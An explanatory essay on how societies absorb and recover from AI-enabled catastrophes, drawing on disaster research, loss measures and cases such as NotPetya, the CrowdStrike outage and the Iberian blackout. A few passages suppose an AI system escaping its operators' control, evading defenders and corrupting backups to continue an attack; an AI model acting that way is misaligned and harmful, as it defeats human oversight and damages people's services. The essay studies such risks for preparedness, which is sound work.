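# Social resilience to AI-enabled catastrophe and how it shapes risk

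## What resilience and a risk profile mean

Social resilience is the ability of a society to absorb a large shock, keep its essential functions going, recover, and adapt afterwards. Ecologists, earthquake engineers and disaster agencies each developed a version of the idea before modern AI existed. People who study AI risk have borrowed from all of them because the damage an AI system does depends only partly on the system. The same attack, run with the same model, can disrupt one country for a week and its neighbour for a year. No AI system has yet caused a national catastrophe, so most knowledge about surviving one comes from other kinds of disaster, statistics on countries and formal models.

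In a hypothetical attack, a criminal group uses an AI model to find a flaw in the software that hospitals, pharmacies and banks use to exchange records and payments. Its AI agents then break into thousands of networks over one weekend. In country A, the hospitals keep paper procedures and practise them twice a year, the banks run a second payment system, and the national cyber response centre has staff it can send out to help. Essential services fall to 60% of normal and recover over ten days. Country B uses the same software but runs all of it through a single provider. Few of its nurses have ever filled in a paper drug chart, and its response centre has only a dozen staff. Essential services there fall to 40% of normal and take thirty days to recover.

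### The terms, applied to the two countries

The hazard is the event or process that could cause harm, here the AI-assisted attack, and it is identical in A and B. Exposure means the people, systems and assets that the hazard can reach. The United Nations office for disaster risk reduction (UNISDR, 2015) used the word for the location of people, housing and infrastructure in hazard-prone areas. That definition works for floods but fits software awkwardly, because a hospital's exposure to a cyberattack depends on which programs it runs and what they connect to. A country can also raise its exposure within hours by installing the same update everywhere.

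UNISDR also found it increasingly difficult to separate the natural and human sides of a hazard, since urbanisation and climate change alter the floods and storms themselves. An AI hazard is entirely human-made. People build it, release it and sometimes aim it, so its likelihood can depend on how well prepared they think they are. The likelihood of an earthquake does not, and much of the difficulty in applying disaster research to AI comes from this difference.

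Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm when a hazard reaches it. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) includes physical, social, economic and environmental conditions, so poverty and poor public health count as much as old software does. B's dependence on one provider is a vulnerability. Coping capacity is what a society can draw on in the immediate aftermath, such as A's response teams and the hospitals that have rehearsed. *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, from Dominica's Office of Disaster Management, reproduces UN terms in which "capacity" includes social relationships, leadership and management as well as equipment. Adaptive capacity works over years. B is using it if it requires a second payment system and trains more responders after its bad month.

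These terms overlap. B's untrained nurses, for example, could count as either a background condition or a gap in the response. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the overlap between vulnerability and coping capacity in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a proposal for scoring countries' readiness for AI shocks. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if a society made no meaningful response, which would separate the two cleanly, but they judged this too hard to put into practice. Countries do respond, so nobody can observe the harm that would occur without a response. They also count measures that make an attack less likely as adaptive capacity, which extends the term from recovery to prevention.

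### Returning to the old state, or reorganising

Official definitions differ on the goal of recovery. In the United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030*, the resilience of a system, community or society struck by a hazard includes the "preservation and restoration of its essential basic structures and functions". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, also includes resisting, absorbing and recovering, but adds "adapt". Adapting matters for B because restoring everything exactly as it was would also restore its dependence on the single provider.

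In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) distinguished two properties of systems such as forests and lakes. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is a system's persistence, meaning its ability to absorb change and still maintain the same relationships between its parts. A system can be very stable but not very resilient, or the reverse.

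His example of an unstable but resilient system was the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect, is extremely rare there for decades, then multiplies when a run of dry years coincides with stands of mature fir, and kills most of that fir. This had happened six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out the spruce and birch, and each outbreak gives the spruce and birch room to grow again. The violent swings in insect numbers keep all the species in the forest, though the forest would seem a failure if judged by how steady those numbers were.

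In Lake Michigan, by contrast, the annual catch of lake trout fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose noticeably for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the fish had nearly disappeared. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, although there were still very few lampreys at the time. Holling blamed decades of heavy fishing, which had reduced the population's ability to absorb an unexpected shock while the catch records showed no obvious sign of trouble. He thought something else would have triggered the collapse if the lamprey had not.

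He described this using the term "domain of attraction", the range of conditions from which a system returns to its usual state. Outside that range, the system shifts to a different state and may stay there. Several fish populations in the Great Lakes, for example, failed to recover even after fishing eased. Resilience depends on how large the domain is and how hard a push it takes to move the system out of it where the boundary is easiest to cross. Neither can be inferred from years of smooth operation. A hospital system that has run full for twenty years without a crisis may be resilient, or it may be close to collapse, as the trout fishery was in 1940.

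Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces the word from Holling's article to the protection of critical infrastructure, by way of Amory and Hunter Lovins's book *Brittle Power*, which called for a "design science of resilience". The idea probably appealed to planners because Holling's approach doesn't require anyone to predict the shock. He recommended keeping options open, preserving variety and assuming ignorance. For AI that is an advantage, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies the difficulty of preparing for unknown future incidents as the central challenge in this field.

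The forest analogy is limited because people disagree about which of their society's relationships should persist. A corrupt government, for example, can be very resilient in Holling's sense. Gandhi and colleagues point to a related tension in the research on societies. Coping tends to preserve the existing structure, while adaptation may mean giving it up. The two can also compete for the same money. For example, every contract B signs to get its old network running again by Friday makes that network harder to replace.

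### Measuring the loss

Earthquake engineers wanted a number. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed one as part of a framework for the seismic resilience of communities. Write *Q*(*t*) for the quality of a service at time *t*, as a percentage of normal, with the shock at *t*₀ and full recovery at *t*₁. The loss is then

*L* = ∫ [100 − *Q*(*t*)] d*t*, taken from *t*₀ to *t*₁.

The loss is the sum of each day's shortfall. On a graph, it is the area between the lines for normal and actual service, measured in percentage-point-days. When service drops at once and recovers at a steady rate, this area is a triangle, so the loss is half the depth times the duration. Country A loses ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point-days, and Country B loses ½ × 60 × 30 = 900.

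B's loss is four and a half times A's, although its services fell only one and a half times as far, because B took three times as long to recover. Had B fallen just as far but recovered in ten days, it would have lost 300. Had it fallen only to 60% but still taken thirty days, it would have lost 600. For B, then, faster recovery would reduce the loss more than a smaller initial drop. In later work on the framework, Bruneau and Reinhorn call limiting the drop robustness and recovering quickly rapidity. They name redundancy, such as A's second payment system, and resourcefulness as the means to both. They also count a lower chance of failure as part of resilience. They meant the measure to cover critical infrastructure in man-made disasters too, so applying it to a cyberattack fits their purpose.

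The loss depends on the shape of the recovery as well as the depth and length of the disruption. If A's services stayed at 60% for eight days and then recovered over the next two, the loss would be 360 instead of 200. But the score can hide large differences in suffering. A total blackout of two days scores 200, the same as A, but a hospital with one day of generator fuel would be much better off with A's ten days of partial service. The percentage is also an average over everyone, so it can look acceptable while one region has no service.

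A deeper limit is that the measure rewards a fast return to normal with little fluctuation, which Holling defines as stability rather than resilience. B's score doesn't improve if it comes back with a better network, unless *Q* can rise above 100. If B never returns to normal, there is no *t*₁ and the area grows without end, which helps show why resilience offers so little against irreversible harm.

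### Risk profiles

A country's risk profile is the likelihood of losses of each size, from small and frequent to vast and rare, so a single attack is not enough to describe it. As an invented example, suppose a country faces three possible shocks a year, each with its own chance and a loss in arbitrary units. Multiplying each shock's chance by its loss gives its expected loss, the average per year over a very long run. Now suppose the country invests in resilience, which halves the two smaller losses but does not reduce the largest.

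| Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss | Expected loss after the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Share from the rarest event | | about 63% | about 77% |

The country's total loss has fallen by nearly a fifth. The rare event is no more likely or severe than before, and its share rose to 77% only because the other losses shrank, so the increase doesn't mean that resilience did harm. The larger share does affect where the next effort should go. Halving the largest loss alone would have reduced the total to 1.1, a bigger gain than halving both of the others.

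Experience will not push the country in that direction. Over thirty years it has a 96% chance of meeting the smallest shock at least once, a 26% chance of meeting the middle one, and a 3% chance of meeting the largest. Officials will repeatedly see their programme succeed against the shocks it handles well. If that success made people bolder, and their boldness raised the yearly chance of the largest shock from 0.1% to only 0.13%, the expected loss would return to 1.6 and the whole gain would be gone. We would need evidence to know whether people do behave like that.

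Expected loss also has a weakness, because it counts a loss of 1,000 as exactly twenty times as bad as a loss of 50. If there is a threshold like Holling's between the two, beyond which the society does not recover, expected loss understates how bad the rare event is.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers set out a scale of severity in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for national security officials published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The scale ranks events by states' ability to respond. An emergency requires local crisis management, and a disaster requires a regional response. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and the state at first cannot manage its effects or mismanages them, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state and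 ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

This makes "catastrophe" largely relative to the country struck. The same hypothetical cyberattack might be a disaster in A and a catastrophe in B. A small state will reach the threshold sooner than a large one, and a badly governed state can reach it through mismanagement alone. The requirement of large losses sets some minimum, though the primer's summary gives no figure for it. Only the existential level is the same for every country, because it is judged against the combined capacity of all states.

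A relative scale is sensible for a government deciding when to call in the army, but it creates a problem for research on resilience. Whether an event counts as a catastrophe already depends partly on the country's resilience, so a finding that resilient countries suffer fewer catastrophes would be true partly by definition. Comparisons between countries therefore need to report the losses themselves, in deaths, money or percentage-point-days, alongside the label "catastrophe".

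Several kinds of AI hazard could take a country up this scale. AI can help attackers break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. It can bring down infrastructure or markets that rely on it, as when automated trading turns a bad day into a financial meltdown. Operators can also lose control of an AI system that goes on acting against their wishes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as something to plan for in advance, like other emergencies.

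Some of these hazards are closer than others. In June 2024, Drexel and Withers judged that AI did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any domain, at least not obviously. By August 2026, the Singapore Consensus treated the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as a problem to address in the coming months and as practice for handling worse ones. Drexel and Withers also warn that AI tools can degrade public information and so weaken a state's ability to cope with any crisis, including one that AI did not help cause.

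### The conditions around the developers

Drexel and Withers also list conditions of AI development that shape the risk: corporate and geopolitical competition, deficient safety cultures, too little investment in technical safety research, "engineering memory life cycles" (roughly, the loss of old lessons as the people who learned them leave), and social resilience. Social resilience is the only one that describes everyone who has to live with AI rather than the people who build it.

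The placement can be explained in at least two ways, which have opposite implications for risk. A society that survives its accidents can study them and make developers do better, but expecting to survive them may also lead it to let developers take more chances. The primer's summary does not favor either explanation, but it notes that the problems it lists are most dangerous in combination.

Drexel and Withers' most contested claim is that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to originate in China, because the Communist Party is pushing AI development, has a record of mishandling crises and censors news of accidents. They offer this as a judgement, and the summary gives no count of accidents by country to support it. They recommend that the United States plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad and strengthen its own resilience against them. This recommendation holds up even for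 a reader who rejects the claim about China, because a country can strengthen its own resilience even though it can't regulate another country's laboratories.

Competitive pressure is the incentive to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may get ahead. A company with a two-month lead would lose it by spending two months on extra tests, so it may skip them even if everyone there wants to run them. States competing with each other face the same incentive. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND disputes that caution and competition must conflict, arguing that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national strategy.

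Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people in an organisation notice danger, report it and act on it. The phrase came into use after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Suppose an engineer sees a model behave oddly in a test the week before launch. Even if written policy requires her to report it, the culture determines whether she does and whether anyone then delays the launch.

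A technology and whatever it connects to are tightly coupled when they have so little slack that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the term famous in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. Perrow argued that some systems are both tightly coupled and complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. In these systems, small faults that would be harmless separately combine faster than people can work out what is going on. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, and he doubted that more safety devices would prevent them, since each device adds complexity.

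A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. Country B's records and payments were both complex and tightly coupled, because they all ran through one provider. Other scholars, including Todd La Porte at Berkeley, answered Perrow with the examples of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to meet both of his conditions but still go years without a major accident, thanks to constant training and crews who report their own mistakes. The dispute is over how far a good safety culture can make up for a system with no slack, and the place to look for an answer is the record of technologies that have already failed.

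## How societies came through past technological failures

Four well-documented failures since 2017 show how a fault in shared technology reaches the public and what determines how long the damage lasts. They are the NotPetya malware, the faulty CrowdStrike update, the Iberian blackout, and the attacks on Ukraine's networks and power grid. AI caused none of them, but all four hit many people at once through shared systems, as a serious AI failure probably would.

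### NotPetya, 2017

In June 2017 attackers hid malware, which researchers named NotPetya, in an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program used by many companies doing business in Ukraine. The malware spread through office networks using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It encrypted each computer and demanded a ransom, but paying didn't bring the files back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Ukraine was presumably the target, although much of the damage fell on companies elsewhere.

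A global cyberattack hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, infecting more than 60,000 PCs across 120 countries and costing a reported $300 million in lost revenue, according to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk's global cyber attack*. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, which would normally take six months. According to Ti Insight, a logistics research firm, he also said that volume fell by only 20% because people handled the other 80% by hand.

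If volume stayed 20% down for all ten days, Maersk lost the equivalent of two days of normal shipping. With no computers and no manual work, it would have lost about ten. These figures rely on the chairman's account. Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, says the full rebuild took five weeks. Both accounts could be right if the essential systems came back first. But the chairman was speaking on stage and Deloitte was advertising its own work, so both had reasons to present the recovery favorably.

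Luck also helped Maersk recover from the NotPetya malware. The company kept about 150 copies of the servers that record who may log in to what, and each copy updated the others. This protects against one server breaking down, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them together. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that a single copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had knocked it offline before the malware arrived. Staff carried its data to England and used it to rebuild the network.

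### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

The next failure came from a faulty software update, not an attack. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, so a crash in the software brings down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a new configuration file. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, found that the file made the software look for a twenty-first piece of data when only twenty existed. Testing had missed the mismatch because earlier files had never used the twenty-first field.

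CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the file had crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1% of the total, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that could no longer start. Someone generally had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file, and machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key.

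CrowdStrike's chief executive said that 97% of the affected software was running again by 25 July, six days later. That figure covers computers, and the services that relied on them recovered at different speeds. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered sooner. Delta's disruption outlasted the original fault because, the airline said, its crew-scheduling system couldn't process so many changes at once, which left it with aircraft and crews but no reliable way to match them.

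### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The most thorough account is the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel blamed a combination of factors, most of them related to voltage, which has to stay within a set range. Power stations and devices called shunt reactors help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing any work.

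Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators followed their protocol, which included switching on extra lines and reducing exports to France. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up. At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Every plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. Badajoz lost 727 megawatts nineteen seconds later, and five provinces lost another 928 a second after that. The Iberian grid had collapsed within 27 seconds of the first trip.

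An automatic system disconnected customers, the usual remedy when supply falls short of demand, but this could not stop a collapse driven by excess voltage. Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch on the rest manually and ran out of time.

The parties disagree about who should have prevented the Iberian blackout. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said its daily planning assumed generators would meet their legal obligations. ENTSO-E found that some conventional plants had not met the reactive power requirements, but also that Spain allowed higher voltages than Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants operate at a fixed setting, so they didn't respond to changes in voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects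 the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

Spain and Portugal restored power in different ways after the blackout of 28 April 2025. Spain first drew power from France and Morocco, then added plants capable of a "black start", meaning they can start without any supply from the grid (Gouverneur, 2025). Portugal started with two such plants of its own and connected to Spain later. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day, and Spain's at 04:00 (Power Peak Digest). By 07:00, Red Eléctrica was meeting 99.95% of Spanish demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

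About 55% of Spain's supply was back by 22:55. Joining these points with straight lines gives a loss of roughly 39 percentage-point-days, a fifth of what Maersk lost in shipping volume. This score doesn't count deaths. Officials confirmed eight, some from generator fumes and candle fires. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared actual deaths with the number predicted for an ordinary week by a model trained on data from 2010 to 2024. It estimated that Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them.

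The estimate is uncertain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, with an interval that included zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. They found no clear excess in Portugal at all.

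### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine keeps suffering new shocks, so there is no single drop and recovery to measure. Sizeland (2025), in *For the US and the free world, security demands a resilience-first approach*, describes how Ukraine responded in the first weeks of the Russian invasion. Government ministries kept operating by using data and software hosted in Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud data centres. Kyiv's city government reprogrammed its public services app within 72 hours to give air-raid alerts, directions to shelters and news of pharmacy supplies. Thousands of volunteers offered to defend Ukrainian networks.

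Sizeland wrote for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, to persuade governments to invest in resilience, and she gives no figures for the services Ukraine lost. She also says decisions made before the invasion had already moved the critical systems to the cloud. Microsoft's own account, *Defending Ukraine* (2022), gives less credit to advance planning. Ukrainian law barred government bodies from keeping data in the public cloud until parliament changed it about a week before the invasion, and much of the move took place in the ten weeks that followed.

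The worst known cyberattack on civilian services during the war in Ukraine hit Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023. Hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at the company, which had about 24 million subscribers. Kyivstar took eight days to restore all its services, and meanwhile people queued to buy SIM cards from its competitors.

Physical attacks have done far more damage to Ukraine's power grid. Russia began striking it systematically with missiles and drones in October 2022. In June 2024 President Zelensky said that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. The grid operator has kept the system running by repairing what it can and rationing power through scheduled cuts. It has also imported electricity since March 2022, when Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's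 about a year ahead of plan. Engineers had disconnected Ukraine's grid from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a test hours before the invasion.

### What shortened the recoveries

Spare capacity is equipment or staff that normally stands idle and can take over when something fails. Many Spanish hospitals had backup generators, which kept scanners and medical records working through the blackout and could also power ambulances parked there. The unconnected shunt reactors were also spare capacity, but they made no difference because they took minutes to connect and the failure took seconds.

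Manual fallback replaces the broken system with a slower one that doesn't depend on the same equipment. Maersk is the best example. Containers spend weeks at sea, so clerks with telephones could keep up. Manual fallback also requires people who still know how to use the slower system. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, gathered reports from the country's ambulance services and found that some still had old analogue radios, but staff were often unfamiliar with them. After the CrowdStrike crash, many machines could only be repaired by hand, which was the main reason recovery took days.

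Being able to disconnect parts of a system limits how far a failure spreads. As the Iberian grid fell out of sync with the rest of Europe, protective devices automatically cut the lines to France. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* counts this among the things that worked, since the rest of the continent kept its power. But the disconnection didn't protect Spain and Portugal, whose grids collapsed three seconds after the lines opened, and Spain then needed those lines to restart. Disconnection also protected the server in Ghana, but by accident.

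When people use a variety of suppliers, one supplier's mistake can't stop everyone. The CrowdStrike update didn't affect Apple and Linux computers, and China escaped most of the disruption because few organisations there used the product. Kyivstar's customers could switch to its competitors. But Ukraine made its government data safer by concentrating it with a few large American cloud companies, which could store it in several countries, out of range of Russian missiles. Differences in rules can also do harm. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel wants Spain and Portugal to harmonise their voltage limits.

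Practised staff matter more in the recovery than in the collapse. Perrow and La Porte disagreed over how far training can prevent accidents in tightly coupled systems, and the collapse supports Perrow, because no training would have let an operator diagnose and stop a cascade in 27 seconds. Restoring two national grids overnight took hours of coordinated work by people who had plans for it, and the panel's coordinator, Klaus Kaschnitz, called the result "quite rapid". Some black-start plants, which are meant to start without power from the grid, still failed to start. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel wants these plants tested, preferably every three years.

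The ambulance services are a partial counterexample. None of them had a plan for a blackout, according to Castro-Delgado and colleagues, but they suspended routine transport, monitored their fuel and batteries, and moved patients who depended on machines at home. Kyiv's app was also improvised successfully. But at least one person in Spain died when a home ventilator lost power. The researchers recommend keeping records of such patients, which are hard to compile once the phones are failing.

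Outside help works when the helpers haven't suffered the same shock. France and Morocco still had power to send to Spain, and Deloitte still had working computers. The benefit to Spain is harder to judge because Portugal restarted its grid on its own and finished more than three hours before Spain. But Portugal had far less to restore. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 5,900 megawatts in Portugal and 25,638 in Spain. After the CrowdStrike failure, by contrast, every customer needed technicians on the same morning. CrowdStrike and Microsoft later said that Delta had turned down their offers of help, while Delta blamed CrowdStrike for the damage.

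The evidence is weakest for prompt and truthful public information. In principle, it tells people what to do and stops them from acting on a wrong explanation. CrowdStrike's quick statement that no attack had taken place probably helped, because technicians who suspect an intruder will handle a machine differently. *When the lights went out* records that Portugal's authorities activated a crisis communication plan 32 minutes after the power failed. Spain sent no mass text alerts, but this may not explain its extra deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou list several other possible reasons, including the length of the outage and how each country organises care for the elderly. Patchy mobile coverage would also have kept many people from receiving a text.

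The National Academies' *Resilience for Compounding and Cascading Events* (2022) warns that after a disaster, communities often replace a brittle system with a similarly brittle one. To avoid this, investigators need records of what failed. The panel in Spain could not explain several of the early disconnections because the plants' owners said they had no fault logs. CrowdStrike had better information about its own mistake, and it promised to release future files in stages so that a bad one would crash a few machines first.

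### How far this carries over to AI

Four cases can't show how much each of these mechanisms helps, because there are more mechanisms than cases and several occurred together. Maersk, for example, had manual work, outside help and a lucky backup, so nobody can say how it would have managed with only two of them. Inquiries also follow conspicuous failures. A blackout that a well-placed reactor prevented doesn't get a long report, and companies that went bankrupt or quietly paid a ransom leave few records. The four cases were chosen because their records are good, which probably favours large organisations that could afford to recover.

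Some AI shocks would still resemble past failures. If a company changed a widely used AI model and thousands of services began to make the same error, the failure would be similar to the CrowdStrike outage. Reversing the change might be easier, since many models run on the provider's own servers and nobody would have to visit each customer's machine. Staff would still have to sort out, one by one, the payments the model had already sent or the records it had deleted, as Delta had to do with its crew assignments. Malware written with AI's help could behave much as NotPetya did, and offline backups and manual procedures should work against it for the same reasons.

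These cases stop resembling an AI-enabled catastrophe when the AI can respond to the people fighting it. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, and voltage cannot plan a response. Ukraine is the closest of the four cases because Russian forces change their targets as Ukraine repairs its grid, but they adapt over weeks and months. An AI agent inside a network might detect within minutes that defenders were disconnecting machines, then move to others or corrupt the backups. Rebuilding from a copy like the one in Ghana depends on the copy being clean and the attacker having stopped. An AI system that its operators could no longer control might corrupt the copy and continue the attack.

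Other AI hazards would do damage that reinstalling software can't repair. A pathogen designed with AI's help would spread through people, and closing a border or a school does harm that unplugging a server doesn't. A failure in a model that most countries use could also strike all of them on the same day, leaving no country to lend support as France and Morocco did. Manual fallback may also weaken as organisations give more work to AI. Maersk's staff could book cargo by hand in 2017 because they knew how to do the work without the software, but a company that had automated the whole job ten years earlier might employ nobody who did.

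## What separates countries that recover well from those that do not

Comparing dozens of countries after many disasters can in principle show what four case studies could not. Researchers take an outcome, such as deaths, and check whether it tends to be lower in countries with some trait, such as high income, after allowing for other differences. But countries don't get these traits at random. Denmark is rich, well governed and trusting, and researchers can't easily use statistics to tell which of these helps. Most studies also count deaths or lost output over a whole period, so they combine the depth of the initial drop with the speed of the recovery.

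### Wealth

*The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compared yearly deaths in 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Richer nations had no fewer natural disasters than poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. Death rates from disasters have also fallen since the first half of the twentieth century, when single events that killed over a million people were not rare. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* attributes this fall mainly to better protection.

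Noy (2009), in *The macroeconomic consequences of disasters*, found that developing countries and small economies lost much more output than developed or large ones after disasters of similar relative size. Countries with higher incomes, higher literacy rates, better institutions and more trade lost less. So did countries with larger foreign currency reserves, perhaps because they could keep paying for imports while their own factories stood idle.

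Richer countries tended to have fewer excess deaths during COVID-19 too, at least among countries with good records. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) ranked a selection of countries by excess deaths, adjusted for age. The ranking had a correlation of −0.69 with income per person, where −1 would mean that richer countries always had fewer excess deaths than poorer ones.

Wealth is therefore the best supported of the proposed causes, but the evidence linking it to fewer deaths comes mostly from ordinary disasters. In a dataset that economists often use, about 60% of disasters in rich countries and 40% in developing ones killed twenty people or fewer, while a handful killed more than 100,000. A pattern that holds across hundreds of floods and storms may not hold for the few extremely deadly events that matter most here.

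The advantage wealth gives in natural disasters may not carry over to AI-enabled attacks, because wealth increases digital dependence as well as the capacity to cope. Suppose a rich country makes 90% of its payments digitally and an attack stops a third of them. A poor country makes 30% digitally, and the same attack stops two-thirds of them. The rich country has protected its network twice as well, but it loses 30% of all its payments while the poor country loses 20%. Kahn could treat the number of earthquakes and storms as roughly equal across rich and poor countries. Exposure to software attacks rises with income, and nobody has measured whether this outweighs the benefit of greater coping capacity.

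### Government capacity and the COVID-19 test

Kahn also found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions. Costa (2012) notes in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* that other researchers had linked lower inequality and corruption to fewer casualties. These traits tend to go with wealth, so several studies may be measuring the same underlying difference.

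The pandemic offered a harder test because experts had scored countries' readiness just before it began. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, first published in October 2019, rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the major EU countries and the UK, higher scores at first went with more COVID deaths per person, a correlation of +0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020 and had reversed to −0.55 by July 2021. Comparing death rates in the first few months mostly shows where the virus arrived first.

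Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and territories over 21 months. They measured infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, because different policies affect each. They adjusted both figures for differences between countries in factors such as income and altitude, and also adjusted the fatality ratio for age and body weight. Neither adjusted figure was meaningfully linked to the GHS Index or the World Health Organization's preparedness scores. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but did well on both figures.

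Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite verdict. For each of 183 countries they calculated

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (*uᵢ* × *pᵢ*),

where *uᵢ* is the American COVID death rate in age group *i* and *pᵢ* is the number of people of that age in the country. The bottom of the fraction is the number who would have died at American rates. Imagine an old country and a young one that each lose 2 people per 1,000. If American rates would have killed 4 per 1,000 in the old country and 1 in the young one, their ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the old country did four times as well although the raw figures are identical.

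Before this adjustment, the correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. With income held constant, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

| | Bollyky and colleagues | Ledesma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to September 2021 | January 2020 to December 2021 |
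| Outcome | Infections per person and deaths per infection, separately | Excess deaths relative to those expected at American rates |
| Held constant | Income and many other factors, with age for deaths per infection | Age and income |
| Scale | Logarithms | Original values |
| Link with GHS score | None of note | Higher score, fewer deaths |

Ledesma and colleagues stress that their method corrects for age and unreported deaths. Those corrections can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Bollyky and colleagues, who had also adjusted deaths for under-reporting and the fatality ratio for age. Both teams took their figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). They used different editions of the index, but this doesn't matter, since Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same result with the older one.

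The choice of outcome could explain part of the gap. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by deaths per infection. If good preparation cut each by a tenth, total deaths would fall by 19%, and a study could miss both smaller effects but detect the combined one. Bollyky and colleagues also held smoking and body weight constant. If a capable health service reduces smoking, this adjustment removes some of the service's estimated benefit. The ratios in the second study ran as high as 14.3. A few countries with extreme values can skew the result when ratios are analysed on their original scale, and taking logarithms reduces their influence.

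The death estimates are a more serious problem. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. Almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lack adequate death records, so each group uses a statistical model to estimate deaths there. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two groups rely too heavily on reported deaths, which are far too low in such places. They may be right. But if IHME's model predicts deaths partly from conditions that also lower a country's score, the model itself creates some of the link.

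The income-adjusted result is also borderline by the team's own standard. Because they tested 57 measures, they set a strict p-value cut-off of 0.0009. The overall score misses it with a p-value of 0.0015, although the reported interval excludes zero. Several of the researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped build the index.

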